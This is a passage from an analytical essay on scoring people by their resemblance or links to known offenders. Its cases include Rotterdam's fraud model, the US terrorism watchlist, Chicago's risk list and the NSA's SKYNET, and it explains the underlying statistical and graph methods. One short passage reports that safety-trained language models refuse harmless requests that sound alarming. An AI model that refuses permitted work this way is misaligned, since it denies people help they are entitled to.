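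The city then reweighted the training cases. Among those labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the rest. This nearly closed the gap on the old applications. But reweighting leaves the labels unchanged, and it doesn't require anyone to check whether they are right.

In 2023 the city tried the new version of Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The city's earlier tests had found the same two biases in its caseworkers.

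In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. Some of the team wanted another year to improve it. The city went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate, without correcting the caseworkers' own biases. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at making these choices.

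### The standard for the US terrorism watchlist

The Dutch labels came from completed investigations, whereas the US terrorism watchlist requires only suspicion. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people, and the FBI-run Threat Screening Center accepts or rejects them. The National Counterterrorism Center's *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2013) sets out the *reasonable suspicion* standard. The nominating agency needs "articulable intelligence or information" that, together with rational inferences, reasonably supports the conclusion that the person is or has been knowingly involved in terrorism or conduct related to it.

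Meeting this standard takes more than a hunch, but the guidance says that "concrete facts are not necessary". A single uncorroborated source can be enough. An arrest for terrorism normally suffices, and a person can stay on the list after being acquitted, because a conviction requires much stronger proof. The ACLU's *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2013), the civil liberties group's introduction to the document, calls this "a very low standard" that even information of questionable reliability can meet. Under the guidance, agencies may not rely on sources they know to be unreliable, but they decide for themselves which sources those are.

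The screening centre receives about 113,000 nominations a year and accepts around 99% of them, according to *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV*, a 2021 ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. The high acceptance rate could mean that the centre's review is lax or that agencies nominate only people who clearly qualify.

Under the main standard, the agency needs specific information about a person's relationship with a terrorist that makes it reasonable to suspect that person of taking part in terrorism. Knowing a terrorist is not enough, and the guidance rules out neutral contacts such as cleaners and delivery drivers. But an agency may infer involvement partly from how often the two people are in contact and how close they are.

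The guidance also allows the government to list some people who don't meet the standard. One code covers people who have a "defined relationship" to a known or suspected terrorist but whose own involvement is unknown. Another covers people against whom there is too little evidence. The National Counterterrorism Center describes the people listed under these exceptions as foreign nationals, including some close relatives of suspects, whom the government lists to help with immigration and visa screening. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that US citizens listed only for their connections may also lose access to faster airport screening, and that permanent residents may face extra immigration checks.

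Some of the people on this list are therefore affiliates, and the government knows it. A classifier trained on the whole list would learn to treat being related to a suspect as a trait of offenders.

The list grew from about 120,000 names in December 2003 to 1.16 million by 2017, about 4,600 of them US citizens. CBS News (2023) put the total at about 2 million at the end of 2023. The FBI planned to remove older entries that lacked enough identifying information (Axios, *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist*, 2023), so the total may have fallen since. Officials said that some people should probably come off the list but that the centre lacked the staff to audit every file regularly.

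### The case for a low standard

Russ Travers, a former intelligence official who helped create the watchlist, told CBS News that being on it "doesn't mean they're a terrorist", only that some agency thinks the person needs a closer look. On this view, the standard for listing someone should be low, because missing an attacker could lead to many deaths, while a needless search delays a traveller.

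In *Elhady v. Kable*, twenty-three people who believed they were on the US terrorist watchlist argued that the government had restricted their freedom without giving them a fair chance to contest it. A district court agreed in 2019. It found a high risk of error because listed people could not learn their status or the reasons for it, no neutral official reviewed the decision to list them, and the criteria were vague.

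The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling in March 2021. It noted that an enhanced airport search usually takes 10 to 15 minutes and that most people who undergo one are not on the list. Some plaintiffs described far worse treatment. Anas Elhady said that border officers had handcuffed him and left him in a room so cold that he passed out. But the court held that a challenge to the whole programme must be based on typical cases, and found that the typical burden did not infringe any liberty the Constitution protects. It also accepted the government's reasons for secrecy. If a terrorist group could find out which of its members were unlisted, it could send those members through the airport.

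The court found no infringement, so it did not have to decide whether the complaints procedure was good enough. According to SC Lawyers Weekly (2021), it still doubted that judges could order a better one, because it thought the government's interest "extraordinarily significant" and the travellers' interests comparatively weak. *Elhady Reversed*, a law review essay, objects that courts routinely defer to claims of national security and so give too little weight to the harm to individuals and the risk of error. The court ruled on what the Constitution requires and made no finding about how many people on the list are terrorists.

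The argument for a low standard is reasonable when a mistaken listing only subjects someone to a short search. It is much weaker when the list becomes training data, because a mistake then also raises the scores of people who resemble the listed person, including many whom no agency has ever suspected.

### Mistaken identity and mistaken inference

Watchlist screening can flag an innocent person in two ways. In an *error of identity*, the system confuses them with somebody on the list, usually because they share a name or date of birth. The 2013 guidance requires enough detail to tell people apart, which is meant to limit these errors. Its example of too little detail is a man called Khan who works as a baker in Kabul. In an *error of inference*, the system has the right person, but the agency drew the wrong conclusion about them or has not updated an old one.

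GAO counted how the government resolved 289 watchlist-related complaints from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023.

| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 |
| Removed from the list | 88 |
| Mistaken for someone on the list | 21 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 |

Of the 268 people who were actually on the list, 97, or more than a third, were removed or moved to a less restrictive part. Not all of these 97 listings were errors of inference, because the government also removes people whose circumstances have changed, such as those who have cut ties with a suspect. People who complain may also have better cases than those who don't. Even so, these 97 cases outnumbered mistaken identities by more than four to one.

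Better identifying details can prevent errors of identity. Airport security also keeps a list of cleared travellers so that it doesn't stop the same people again. These identity errors mostly happen when someone checks a traveller against an existing list, so they don't affect a model's training unless an innocent person's details end up in a suspect's file. Errors of inference do affect training, and they tend to fall on people with something in common, such as where they travel or whom they know. A model can learn those patterns as easily as it learns real signs of wrongdoing.

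### Selective labels and feedback

In machine learning, the *selective labels* problem arises when an outcome is known only for cases that somebody chose to examine. Rotterdam knew whether a recipient had broken a rule only if it had investigated that person. Some offenders were more likely than others to be listed. The problem is worse because investigators often act on things they never record, such as a nervous answer in an interview. Two people can then look identical in the data even though the city had good reason to investigate only one of them.

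A model used to help choose whom to investigate also affects who gets labelled. Rotterdam retrained its model every year on data that included the results of investigations the model had prompted.

The AI provider's two language groups are an example, again with illustrative figures. Each has 500 offenders among 10,000 accounts, but the provider has listed 180 in the first group, which its word filter covers, and only 20 in the second. It now has time to review 2,000 more accounts. If it divides the reviews in proportion to the offenders already listed, 1,800 go to the first group and 200 to the second. If it then picks unlisted accounts at random within each group, staff will find about 59 more offenders in the first and 10 in the second. The first group's share of the list falls only from 90% to 89%, even though the two groups have the same number of offenders. If the provider instead reviews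 only its highest-scoring accounts, all 2,000 reviews may go to the first group, whose share then rises to 92%.

Dividing the reviews between the two groups at least lets the provider compare their hit rates. Staff found an offender in 3.3% of the accounts they reviewed in the first group and 4.8% in the second, which shows that the provider should review more of the second group. If it looked only at totals, it would conclude that the first group was six times as bad. If staff had reviewed only the first group, there would be no hit rate for the second.

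Being on a list can also lead authorities to collect more information about a person. According to The Washington Times (2026), local police who stop someone on the terrorism watchlist are instructed to contact the screening centre, and the FBI uses these reports in its intelligence work. A listed driver may therefore have more reports on file than an unlisted one who commits the same traffic offences. A model that used the number of reports as a feature would treat this difference in reporting as a difference between terrorists and everyone else.

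### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 the Chicago police tested a list of 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of involvement in gun violence. They passed the names to local commanders, who were supposed to step in before any violence happened. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation evaluated the test in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They used propensity score matching to compare people on the list with others who had similar records but were not on it, and they checked whether the city's homicide trend changed.

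People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, and the citywide figures showed no effect either. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list for leads when trying to close shooting cases.

If police check a risk list first when they investigate a shooting, arrests of people on it could rise without any difference in behaviour. Suppose the people on the list and a matched group each commit 20 shootings, and police solve six of those by listed people but only two of those by the matched group. Listed people are then three times as likely to be arrested, and all six arrests may be correct. Anyone who measured the list's success by arrests would think it had picked out the more violent group, and a model retrained on those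 arrests would learn the same thing.

Another possible explanation is that people on the list did commit more shootings, in ways the matching didn't account for. Arrest records can't settle this, because they depend on where the police look. Records of victims are less affected, since a shooting victim usually comes to official attention whether or not they are on a list. But the result for victims doesn't show that the list was inaccurate. Saunders and colleagues measured the effect of being listed by comparing people at similar risk, and even a perfectly accurate list could have produced the same result if it prompted no useful help.

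### Auditing people the model did not flag

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to investigate some people at random, including people with low scores. Rotterdam's random sample is the only reason anyone knows that about 21% of its recipients had broken a rule and that its training data were far from typical. A random audit also gives every kind of offender a chance to be found, including kinds that filters and tips would miss.

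The number of random investigations needed to find one offender depends on how rare offenders are. At Rotterdam's rate, 100 random investigations would find about 21 people who had broken a rule and put the other 79 through a needless investigation. For the AI provider, whose offenders are far rarer, finding each one this way would take more than 800 hours of review, so random audits alone will never give it a useful number of new offenders. It could concentrate the audits on accounts that scored just below the threshold, as long as every account kept a small, known chance of being reviewed and the provider corrected for those chances when it used the results.

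In Amsterdam's first test, staff rechecked applications without any consequences for the applicants, which is one way to reduce the harm. This protects people from losing money over a mistake, but a stranger still reads their file. It is also hard to avoid imposing consequences when the reviewer finds something serious.

Congress.wiki's *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025) describes a bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to check a random selection of its own watchlist nominations every month. These checks could remove people who don't belong on the list, but they would take more staff time. They would not reduce the selective labels problem, because they would not find anyone whom the department had failed to nominate.

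### Grading the labels

A list can also record how strong the evidence is. The provider could grade each account as *confirmed* when a reviewer has seen the misuse, *suspected* when there is some evidence but not enough to be sure, and *linked* when the only evidence is a connection to another account. The provider should also record the offence, because a model trained on a mixture of offences would mostly learn the most common one.

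The difference between the grades matters most for affiliates. Suppose 1% of all accounts use a certain cheap hosting company, and so do 20% of the provider's 300 confirmed offenders. Using that company is then about 20 times as common among offenders as among accounts in general. If someone adds 200 accounts to the list only because they use the same company, 260 of the 500 listed accounts, or 52%, use it, and the apparent likelihood ratio rises from 20 to 52. Every customer of that company then gets a higher score, even though nobody has learned anything new about offenders.

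Only confirmed cases should count as known offenders in training. Unconfirmed cases should stay in the unlabelled pool, since marking them as innocent would be just as unjustified as marking them as offenders. The provider can still review suspected accounts first, because a label can be reliable enough for setting review priorities even if it is too unreliable for training.

Grading takes work because reviewers have to agree on what counts as confirmed, and somebody has to update each grade as new evidence comes in. The US screening centre already struggles to keep its own files up to date. Grades also get lost when organisations share lists. The watchlist has several tiers, but the Fourth Circuit notes that the agencies and companies that consult it don't see the reason a person is listed.

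Leaving out the weaker cases also shortens the training list, which can badly hurt a model, as the previous section showed. The list may become less representative too, because the easiest offenders to confirm are often the careless ones. If skilled offenders leave only enough evidence to be suspected, a model trained on confirmed cases will learn to catch careless offenders instead. The provider could count a suspected account as a fraction of an offender, say 0.3, but to justify that number it would have to know that about 30% of such accounts turn out to be offenders.

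To find out, it could investigate a random sample of its suspected accounts until it has confirmed or cleared each one. This is slow, and some cases will never be settled. But every account it clears is an example that its training data lack, an innocent customer who looked enough like an offender to be suspected.

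## Scoring people by their resemblance to known offenders

An organisation with a list of known offenders can use a model to score everyone else by how much they resemble the people on it. The model compares people using *features*, which are measurable facts such as how many messages an account sends in a day or how many cities a phone appears in each month. Developers usually rescale the features so that one counted in thousands doesn't outweigh one counted in single digits. Each person is then represented by a row of numbers, and the model needs a rule for measuring how similar two rows are.

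### Centroids, neighbours and random forests

The simplest rule uses a *centroid*, which is the average of the known offenders' features. A person's score depends on their distance from it:

distance = √[(x₁ − m₁)² + (x₂ − m₂)² + …]

Here x₁ is the person's value for the first feature, m₁ is the known offenders' average for that feature, and so on. A shorter distance gives a higher score.

However, the average may not match any actual offender. Suppose half of the AI provider's banned accounts send 10 messages a day and the other half, which run automated scripts, send 1,000. The average is 505, so a customer who sends 505 messages a day matches the centroid exactly on this feature, even though no banned account sends that many.

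Nearest-neighbour scoring avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the closest known offender or the closest few. It works well when the list contains several kinds of offender. But if the provider has banned an innocent person, everyone who closely resembles that person gets a high score.

For text, developers often let a neural network produce the features. The network turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. As Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, explain, search engines built this way train the network to pull matching pairs of texts together and push other pairs apart. They then compare two embeddings, a and b, with a measure such as cosine similarity:

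similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, so if a criminal and a malware analyst both ask how a piece of ransomware encrypts files, their questions will have nearly the same embedding.

Centroid and nearest-neighbour scoring are one-class methods, so they ignore how common a trait is among innocent people. A *random forest* uses a comparison group as well as the known offenders. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "does this phone visit more than five cities a month?" The training algorithm gives each tree a random selection of the records. At every step it considers a few randomly chosen features and picks the question that best separates the known offenders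 from the comparison group. A person's score is the share of trees that class them with the offenders.

### The NSA's SKYNET experiment

In 2012 analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a centroid and a random forest on phone records from Pakistan. They described the results in *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. The analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They looked for other people who used their phones in similar ways, rather than tracing calls outward from the couriers. The search covered about 55 million phones that had been active in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

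They turned each phone's record into 80 features describing its daily routine, calls and travel. The couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell towers than a typical phone, because couriers travel more. Another presentation on SKYNET listed behaviours such as swapping SIM cards or handsets unusually often, only receiving calls, visiting airports and making overnight trips.

To test a model, the analysts trained it on six of the couriers' phones and scored the seventh, repeating this until they had held out each phone once. They also scored 100,000 phones drawn at random, assuming that all of them belonged to innocent people. They set the threshold so that the model missed half of the couriers. The false alarm rate is the share of random phones that scored above this threshold. The last column of the table shows each false alarm rate multiplied by 55 million.

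| Model | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 27.5 million |
| Centroid, outgoing features only | 43% | about 24 million |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, with extra phones | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The centroid did little better than guessing when it used only the outgoing features, possibly because the couriers were not all alike. The analysts labelled some of their phones "remote" communications and others "local", so the average may have fallen between two patterns. The analysts also noted that the centroid performed much worse than in earlier experiments once the comparison phones were limited to those seen in Pakistan that had never left the region and didn't belong to the US or its closest intelligence allies. These phones presumably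 had more in common with the couriers' phones than the earlier ones did.

The random forest was far better, and extra training data cut its false alarm rate by another factor of 22. To get this data, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns. Appearing in such a report does not make someone a courier, and because the analysts chose phones whose travel already looked suspicious to them, the model learned their idea of suspicious travel along with whatever real couriers had in common.

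Even at the lowest rate, most of the flags would almost certainly be wrong. For half of them to be right, about 8,800 of the 55 million phones would have to belong to couriers, and the model would catch 4,400 of those. If only 100 phones belonged to couriers, to take an illustrative figure, the model would flag 50 of them and 4,400 other phones.

The analysts also ran the models on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have included 0.64 tasked phones on average. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track".

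The model's 21 tasked phones were about 33 times as many as chance would produce. But the NSA presumably watches many people because they deal with militants, whether or not they are militants themselves. The part of the list visible in the slides included members of Pakistan's spy agency as well as people the NSA linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. A model can therefore raise its count of tasked phones by finding affiliates as well as couriers. If the analysts left the extra training phones in the ranking, some of the 21 may also have been phones the model trained on.

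### The Al Jazeera bureau chief

According to the analysts, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. On their slide, they labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not a member of either group.

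Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son and received several of bin Laden's taped messages. In letters that US forces took from his compound, bin Laden discussed Zaidan's plans for a documentary and worried that the US might be tracking journalists who came to meet al-Qaeda, especially Zaidan. This suggests that al-Qaeda saw him as a useful journalist rather than a member. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said that a journalist's job is "to reach out to everybody" and that he had published every interview he did. He fits the description of an affiliate very well, but the NSA declined to explain the label, so outsiders can't be certain he was a false alarm.

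Zaidan had a number in the government's database of terrorism suspects before SKYNET scored him, and the analysts seem to have presented his high score as a success for the model. But if the government had listed him because of his travel and contacts, the score and the listing were not independent evidence, since both would have resulted from his job.

### Criticism of the test, and how the NSA used the scores

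Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the experiment in Ars Technica. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Ball said there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and the results would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing. He was more measured when speaking to SC Magazine, where he called random forests a good algorithm but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

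The objection about reusing records may apply to the random phones, but not to the couriers' phones, because the analysts held out each of those from training in turn. The slides mention 100,000 random phones in both training and testing but don't make clear whether they were the same phones. If they were, the forest was tested on phones it had already been trained to class as innocent, and its false alarm rate on new phones would be higher.

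The small number of couriers is a more serious problem. If a model catches four out of seven, its true recall could be anywhere from about 18% to 90% at 95% confidence. The false alarm rate is just as unreliable, because the score of one middle-ranking courier effectively sets the threshold. The analysts' other accuracy measure, the *mean reciprocal rank*, can also depend heavily on a single courier. It averages 1 for a courier ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. The extra training data worsened it from 1/9.9 to 1/14, even though the false alarm rate improved. One courier slipping from second place to fourth would more than explain the drop.

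Some commentators went further and suggested that SKYNET's errors had led to drone strikes on innocent people. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that it was unclear whether or how SKYNET had influenced targeting, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. No published document shows that a SKYNET score alone led to a strike. ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a summary of the other presentation, lists "analytic triage" after the automated analysis, which suggests that staff sorted through the results before anyone acted on them.

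Zaidan later sued the US government, believing that it had put him on a list of people it might kill. A federal court dismissed his claim in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the court did not accept that being in an intelligence database meant being on such a list.

Robbins's reply is a good answer to the claim that an algorithm chose whom to kill, but it does not make the scores more accurate. Just Security also called it unlikely that the government used the scores alone. It warned, however, that relying on metadata could still weaken the protection of civilians, partly because the government puts far more effort into identifying targets than into identifying civilians.

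### Why false alarms gather on affiliates

A screen can look accurate overall and still perform badly on affiliates. Suppose 50,000 of the AI provider's ten million accounts belong to affiliates such as security researchers. Suppose also that the provider's new screen is much better than the one in the first section, which wrongly flagged 1% of innocent accounts.

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Flags |
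|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Affiliates | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,949,000 | 0.05% | about 4,975 |

The overall false positive rate is only 0.15%, and precision is 5.7%. The risk of a wrongful flag is one in 2,000 for an ordinary customer but one in five for an affiliate, so affiliates account for 67% of the false positives despite making up 0.5% of the accounts.

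The ratio of false flags on affiliates to false flags on everyone else is the product of two other ratios:

(affiliates / everyone else) × (affiliates' flag rate / everyone else's flag rate)

In this example, other innocent accounts outnumber affiliates 199 to 1, but the screen is 400 times as likely to flag an affiliate. Affiliates therefore receive about two false flags (400/199) for every one that falls on anybody else. They receive most of the false flags whenever the ratio between the two flag rates is larger than the ratio between the two group sizes.

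A flag is 1,800 times as common among offenders as among ordinary customers, but only 4.5 times as common as among affiliates. These likelihood ratios mean the screen is extremely good at telling offenders from the public but poor at telling them from people in the same line of work.

This also limits how much the provider can gain by improving the screen for ordinary customers. If it halved their false positive rate, precision would rise from 5.7% to 6.7%, and affiliates' share of the false positives would grow from 67% to 80%. If it flagged no ordinary customers at all, precision would still be only 8.3%, because it would still flag just as many affiliates.

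### What a random sample leaves out

Many traits that distinguish offenders from the public come from a job, a place or a routine. Couriers travel a lot, but so do lorry drivers, aid workers and reporters. Suppose the provider's model can use two traits: asking about malware and running several accounts at once.

| | Asks about malware | Runs several accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 90% | 60% |
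| Affiliates | 90% | 6% |
| Everyone else | 0.5% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio against a random sample | 95 | 59 |
| Likelihood ratio against affiliates | 1 | 10 |

Asking about malware looks like stronger evidence than running several accounts when known offenders are compared with a random sample of accounts. But asking about malware does not help distinguish offenders from affiliates, while running several accounts is fairly strong evidence for that purpose. A model that learns its weights from a random sample will therefore put too much weight on malware questions when it scores a security researcher.

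In principle, a flexible model could learn that malware questions alone mean little and that the two traits together mean a lot, but only if it has enough examples of innocent people who ask about malware. A random sample may contain very few. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ 2015) points out that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militants. Suppose 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to such reporters, again an illustrative figure. A random sample of 100,000 phones would contain about two of them, too few for a random forest to learn how reporters differ from couriers.

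The analysts could not have learned from the same sample that anything was wrong. If the model flagged all 1,000 reporters, its overall false alarm rate would rise by only 0.0018 percentage points. The model could therefore have a rate of 0.008% and still flag every reporter in Pakistan who covers militants.

Medical researchers know this problem well from studies of diagnostic tests that compare patients who are clearly ill with controls who are clearly well. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call these controls the "healthiest of the healthy" and explain that using them makes a test seem better at identifying healthy people than it is. The researchers cite a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated tests' performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited patients and controls together.

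*CoDEx* (2020), a benchmark built from Wikidata and Wikipedia, measures the same effect in machine learning. It tested whether five models could tell true statements from false ones. When the false statements were made by random substitution, the models were right 97% to 99% of the time. When the false statements were plausible, accuracy fell to between 80% and 84%. *CoDEx* suggests that earlier reports of high accuracy on random substitutions may have led people to believe the task was nearly solved.

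### Adding innocent affiliates to the training data

If a model's training data includes too few innocent people who resemble offenders, the obvious remedy is to add more. Machine-learning researchers call such examples *hard negatives*. Experiments in other fields suggest that adding them helps, though by varying amounts.

In text search, a negative is a passage that does not answer the query. Wischounig and colleagues report that models trained with random negatives scored 0.261 on a standard benchmark, measured by a version of reciprocal rank. Adding negatives that shared words with the query raised the score to 0.299, and repeatedly selecting the negatives that were hardest for the current model raised it to 0.330. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) found that the hardest 5% of negatives were both necessary and sufficient for a model to learn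 well. Hard negatives helped less in *PCNN* (2023), which tested a system for identifying bird species. Replacing negatives from similar species with random ones lowered its accuracy from 88.59% to 86.55%.

These results come from texts and pictures, where a wrong label harms nobody directly, and none of them involves a search for one case in 10,000. The quickest way to collect hard negatives is to label the highest-scoring unlabelled examples as negative, but this is risky because many of them may be positive. One search study that Wischounig and colleagues cite estimated that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages were correct answers. A method that filtered out probable mislabelled examples scored 0.370.

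The shortcut would mean the provider treats every flagged account that isn't on its list as innocent. If the screen flags listed and unlisted offenders at the same rate, those accounts include 630 of the 700 offenders the provider has not yet caught. These offenders would make up only 4% of the new negatives, but the provider would be training its model to clear the people it wants to find. It needs to use affiliates whose innocence somebody has checked as negatives.

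Developers of language models face a related problem, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that sound similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a set of artificial hard negatives, with 18 types of harmless prompt that contain alarming words or topics. A separate safety model filtered out any prompts that were actually harmful. This works for prompts because a reader can often judge a request from its wording. The provider could invent an account history for a security researcher, but it would be guessing how real researchers behave.

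The provider can get real hard negatives by reviewing a random sample of its flagged accounts. If staff reviewed 1,600 of them, they would expect to find about 1,000 affiliates, 500 other innocent customers and 90 offenders, some of them already on the list. Suppose they cleared all 1,000 affiliates and retrained the model, which then flagged 5% of affiliates instead of 20%, but caught 80% of offenders instead of 90%. The table compares this result with the original screen and with two ideal ones.

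| Screen | Offenders caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 14,975 | 5.7% |
| Never flags ordinary customers | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| Retrained with hard negatives | 800 | 7,475 | 9.7% |
| Flags affiliates no more often than anyone else | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |

The retrained screen wrongly flags 7,500 fewer affiliates but misses 100 more offenders. Most of the remaining flags are wrong, and even the ideal screen in the last row has a precision of only 15%. The provider should also compare the retrained screen with the original at a threshold raised until it catches 800 offenders, since raising the threshold would reduce false flags too. Only the improvement beyond that is due to the hard negatives.

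The new examples also make affiliates seem more common than they are. If the provider added 1,000 affiliates to a random sample of 100,000 accounts that already contained about 500, their share of the training data would roughly triple. The model would then give scores that are too low to everyone who resembles them, including offenders. The provider can correct this by giving each affiliate a third of the normal weight, and the model would still learn from a wider variety of affiliates.

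A harder problem is that staff can clear some affiliates much more easily than others. Checking a researcher with an email address at a well-known security company may take five minutes, but a self-taught teenager who studies malware at home may be impossible to clear because nobody can vouch for them. If the hard negatives are mostly company researchers, the model may learn to treat a company address as a sign of innocence. That would not help the teenager, and it would make an offender with a stolen company address harder to catch.

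Hard negatives can't help if the features contain nothing that separates the two groups. If offenders and affiliates had identical records, any threshold that caught 90% of offenders would also flag 90% of affiliates, or 45,000 innocent accounts, however many cleared examples the provider added. A phone's movements may look much the same whether its owner is carrying a message for al-Qaeda or going to interview its leaders. The best evidence that Zaidan was going to interview them was his published work, which was not among SKYNET's features.

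## Scoring people by their links to known offenders

Organisations that screen for fraud, malware or terrorism often score people by whom and what they are connected to, because people with similar records may have very different connections. For example, two customers may both ask about malware, but one shares a payment card with three banned accounts and the other shares one only with an employer. Security researchers use *guilt by association* as an ordinary technical term for raising someone's score because of links to known offenders. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) names three industry systems that detect malware this way.

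### Nodes, edges and label propagation

A *graph* is a set of *nodes* with *edges* between them. For the AI provider, each account could be a node, with an edge between any two accounts that have used the same card, phone or internet connection. A node's *degree* is the number of edges it has, and a *hop* is a step along one edge. (The provider's figures and the small graph below are illustrative.)

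The simplest way to spread suspicion through a graph is *label propagation*. It fixes each known offender's score at 1, starts everyone else at 0, and then repeatedly replaces each person's score with the average of their neighbours' scores. If some people are known to be innocent, the method fixes them at 0 and the other scores settle somewhere in between. With only known offenders, nothing pulls the scores down, so everyone with any path to an offender ends up at 1. A developer who has no known innocents can instead pull each score towards a starting estimate, called a *prior*:

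new score = α × (average of neighbours' scores) + (1 − α) × prior

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The example leaves out the prior because it is close to zero when offenders are as rare as the provider's.

Suppose the provider has banned account A. A, B and C share a flat, C uses a company card belonging to an employer, D, and D shares a laptop with an accountant, E. The edges are A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E, and α is 0.5. In the first round, B's neighbours, A and C, have scores of 1 and 0. These average 0.5, so B's score becomes 0.25. The scores of C's neighbours, A, B and D, average a third, so C's score becomes 0.17. D and E stay at 0 because all their neighbours started at 0.

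| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Final | 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The accountant has a score by the third round, despite having no link to anyone in the flat. These scores are not probabilities, since they depend on the developer's choice of α. Setting α to 0.9 would have raised E's final score from 0.03 to 0.46 without any new information about E.

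B and C both live with A, but C scores lower because C's link to D lowers the average. Someone whose only recorded link was to A would score 0.5. A link to someone like A therefore raises the score most for people with few other recorded contacts, such as new customers.

### Belief propagation

*Belief propagation* treats each link as evidence instead of taking an average. It starts with each node's *prior*, the probability that the node is bad before anyone looks at its links. The *edge potential* sets how strongly a link suggests that the two nodes it connects are alike. A *message* is the evidence that one node passes to another along an edge.

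Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Polonium*, used the method to find malware for the antivirus company Symantec. Their graph linked 48 million computers to the 903 million files found on them. The message from node i to node j about class x, which is either good or bad, is

message(x) = sum over both classes y of [prior of i being y × edge potential(y, x) × product of messages to i from its other neighbours]

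The product leaves out j's message to i, so that j's own evidence doesn't come straight back to it. After several rounds, the algorithm multiplies each node's prior by all its incoming messages and rescales the results so that the probabilities of good and bad add up to 1.

Polonium's edge potential was 0.501 when a file and a computer belonged to the same class and 0.499 when they didn't. If a computer is 99% likely to be bad, its message to a file is 0.99 × 0.501 + 0.01 × 0.499, or about 0.501, for "bad" and about 0.499 for "good". This link multiplies the file's odds of being malware by only 1.004, and 1,000 such links multiply them by 50. If Chau and colleagues had chosen 0.9 and 0.1 instead, one link would have multiplied the odds by about 8, and five links by about 38,000.

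On a graph without loops, belief propagation gives the exact probabilities that its priors and edge potentials imply. Most real graphs have loops, like the triangle of flatmates A, B and C. Evidence from A can reach B both directly and through C, so the algorithm counts it twice.

### Graph neural networks

A *graph neural network* learns from labelled examples how to combine a node's features with its neighbours'. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, write one layer of such a network as

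H_new = σ(Â × H × W)

H is a table with one row of numbers for each node. Multiplying by Â blends each row with the rows of neighbouring nodes, adjusting for degree. W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple function, usually one that turns negative numbers into zeros. Each layer extends the reach by one hop, so a network with two layers uses information from up to two hops away.

A network with separate weights for each type of link can learn that sharing a card matters more than sharing a postcode. But it learns this from the list of known offenders, so if investigators found many of them by following links, the network will learn that links are strong evidence.

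### Results in fraud and security

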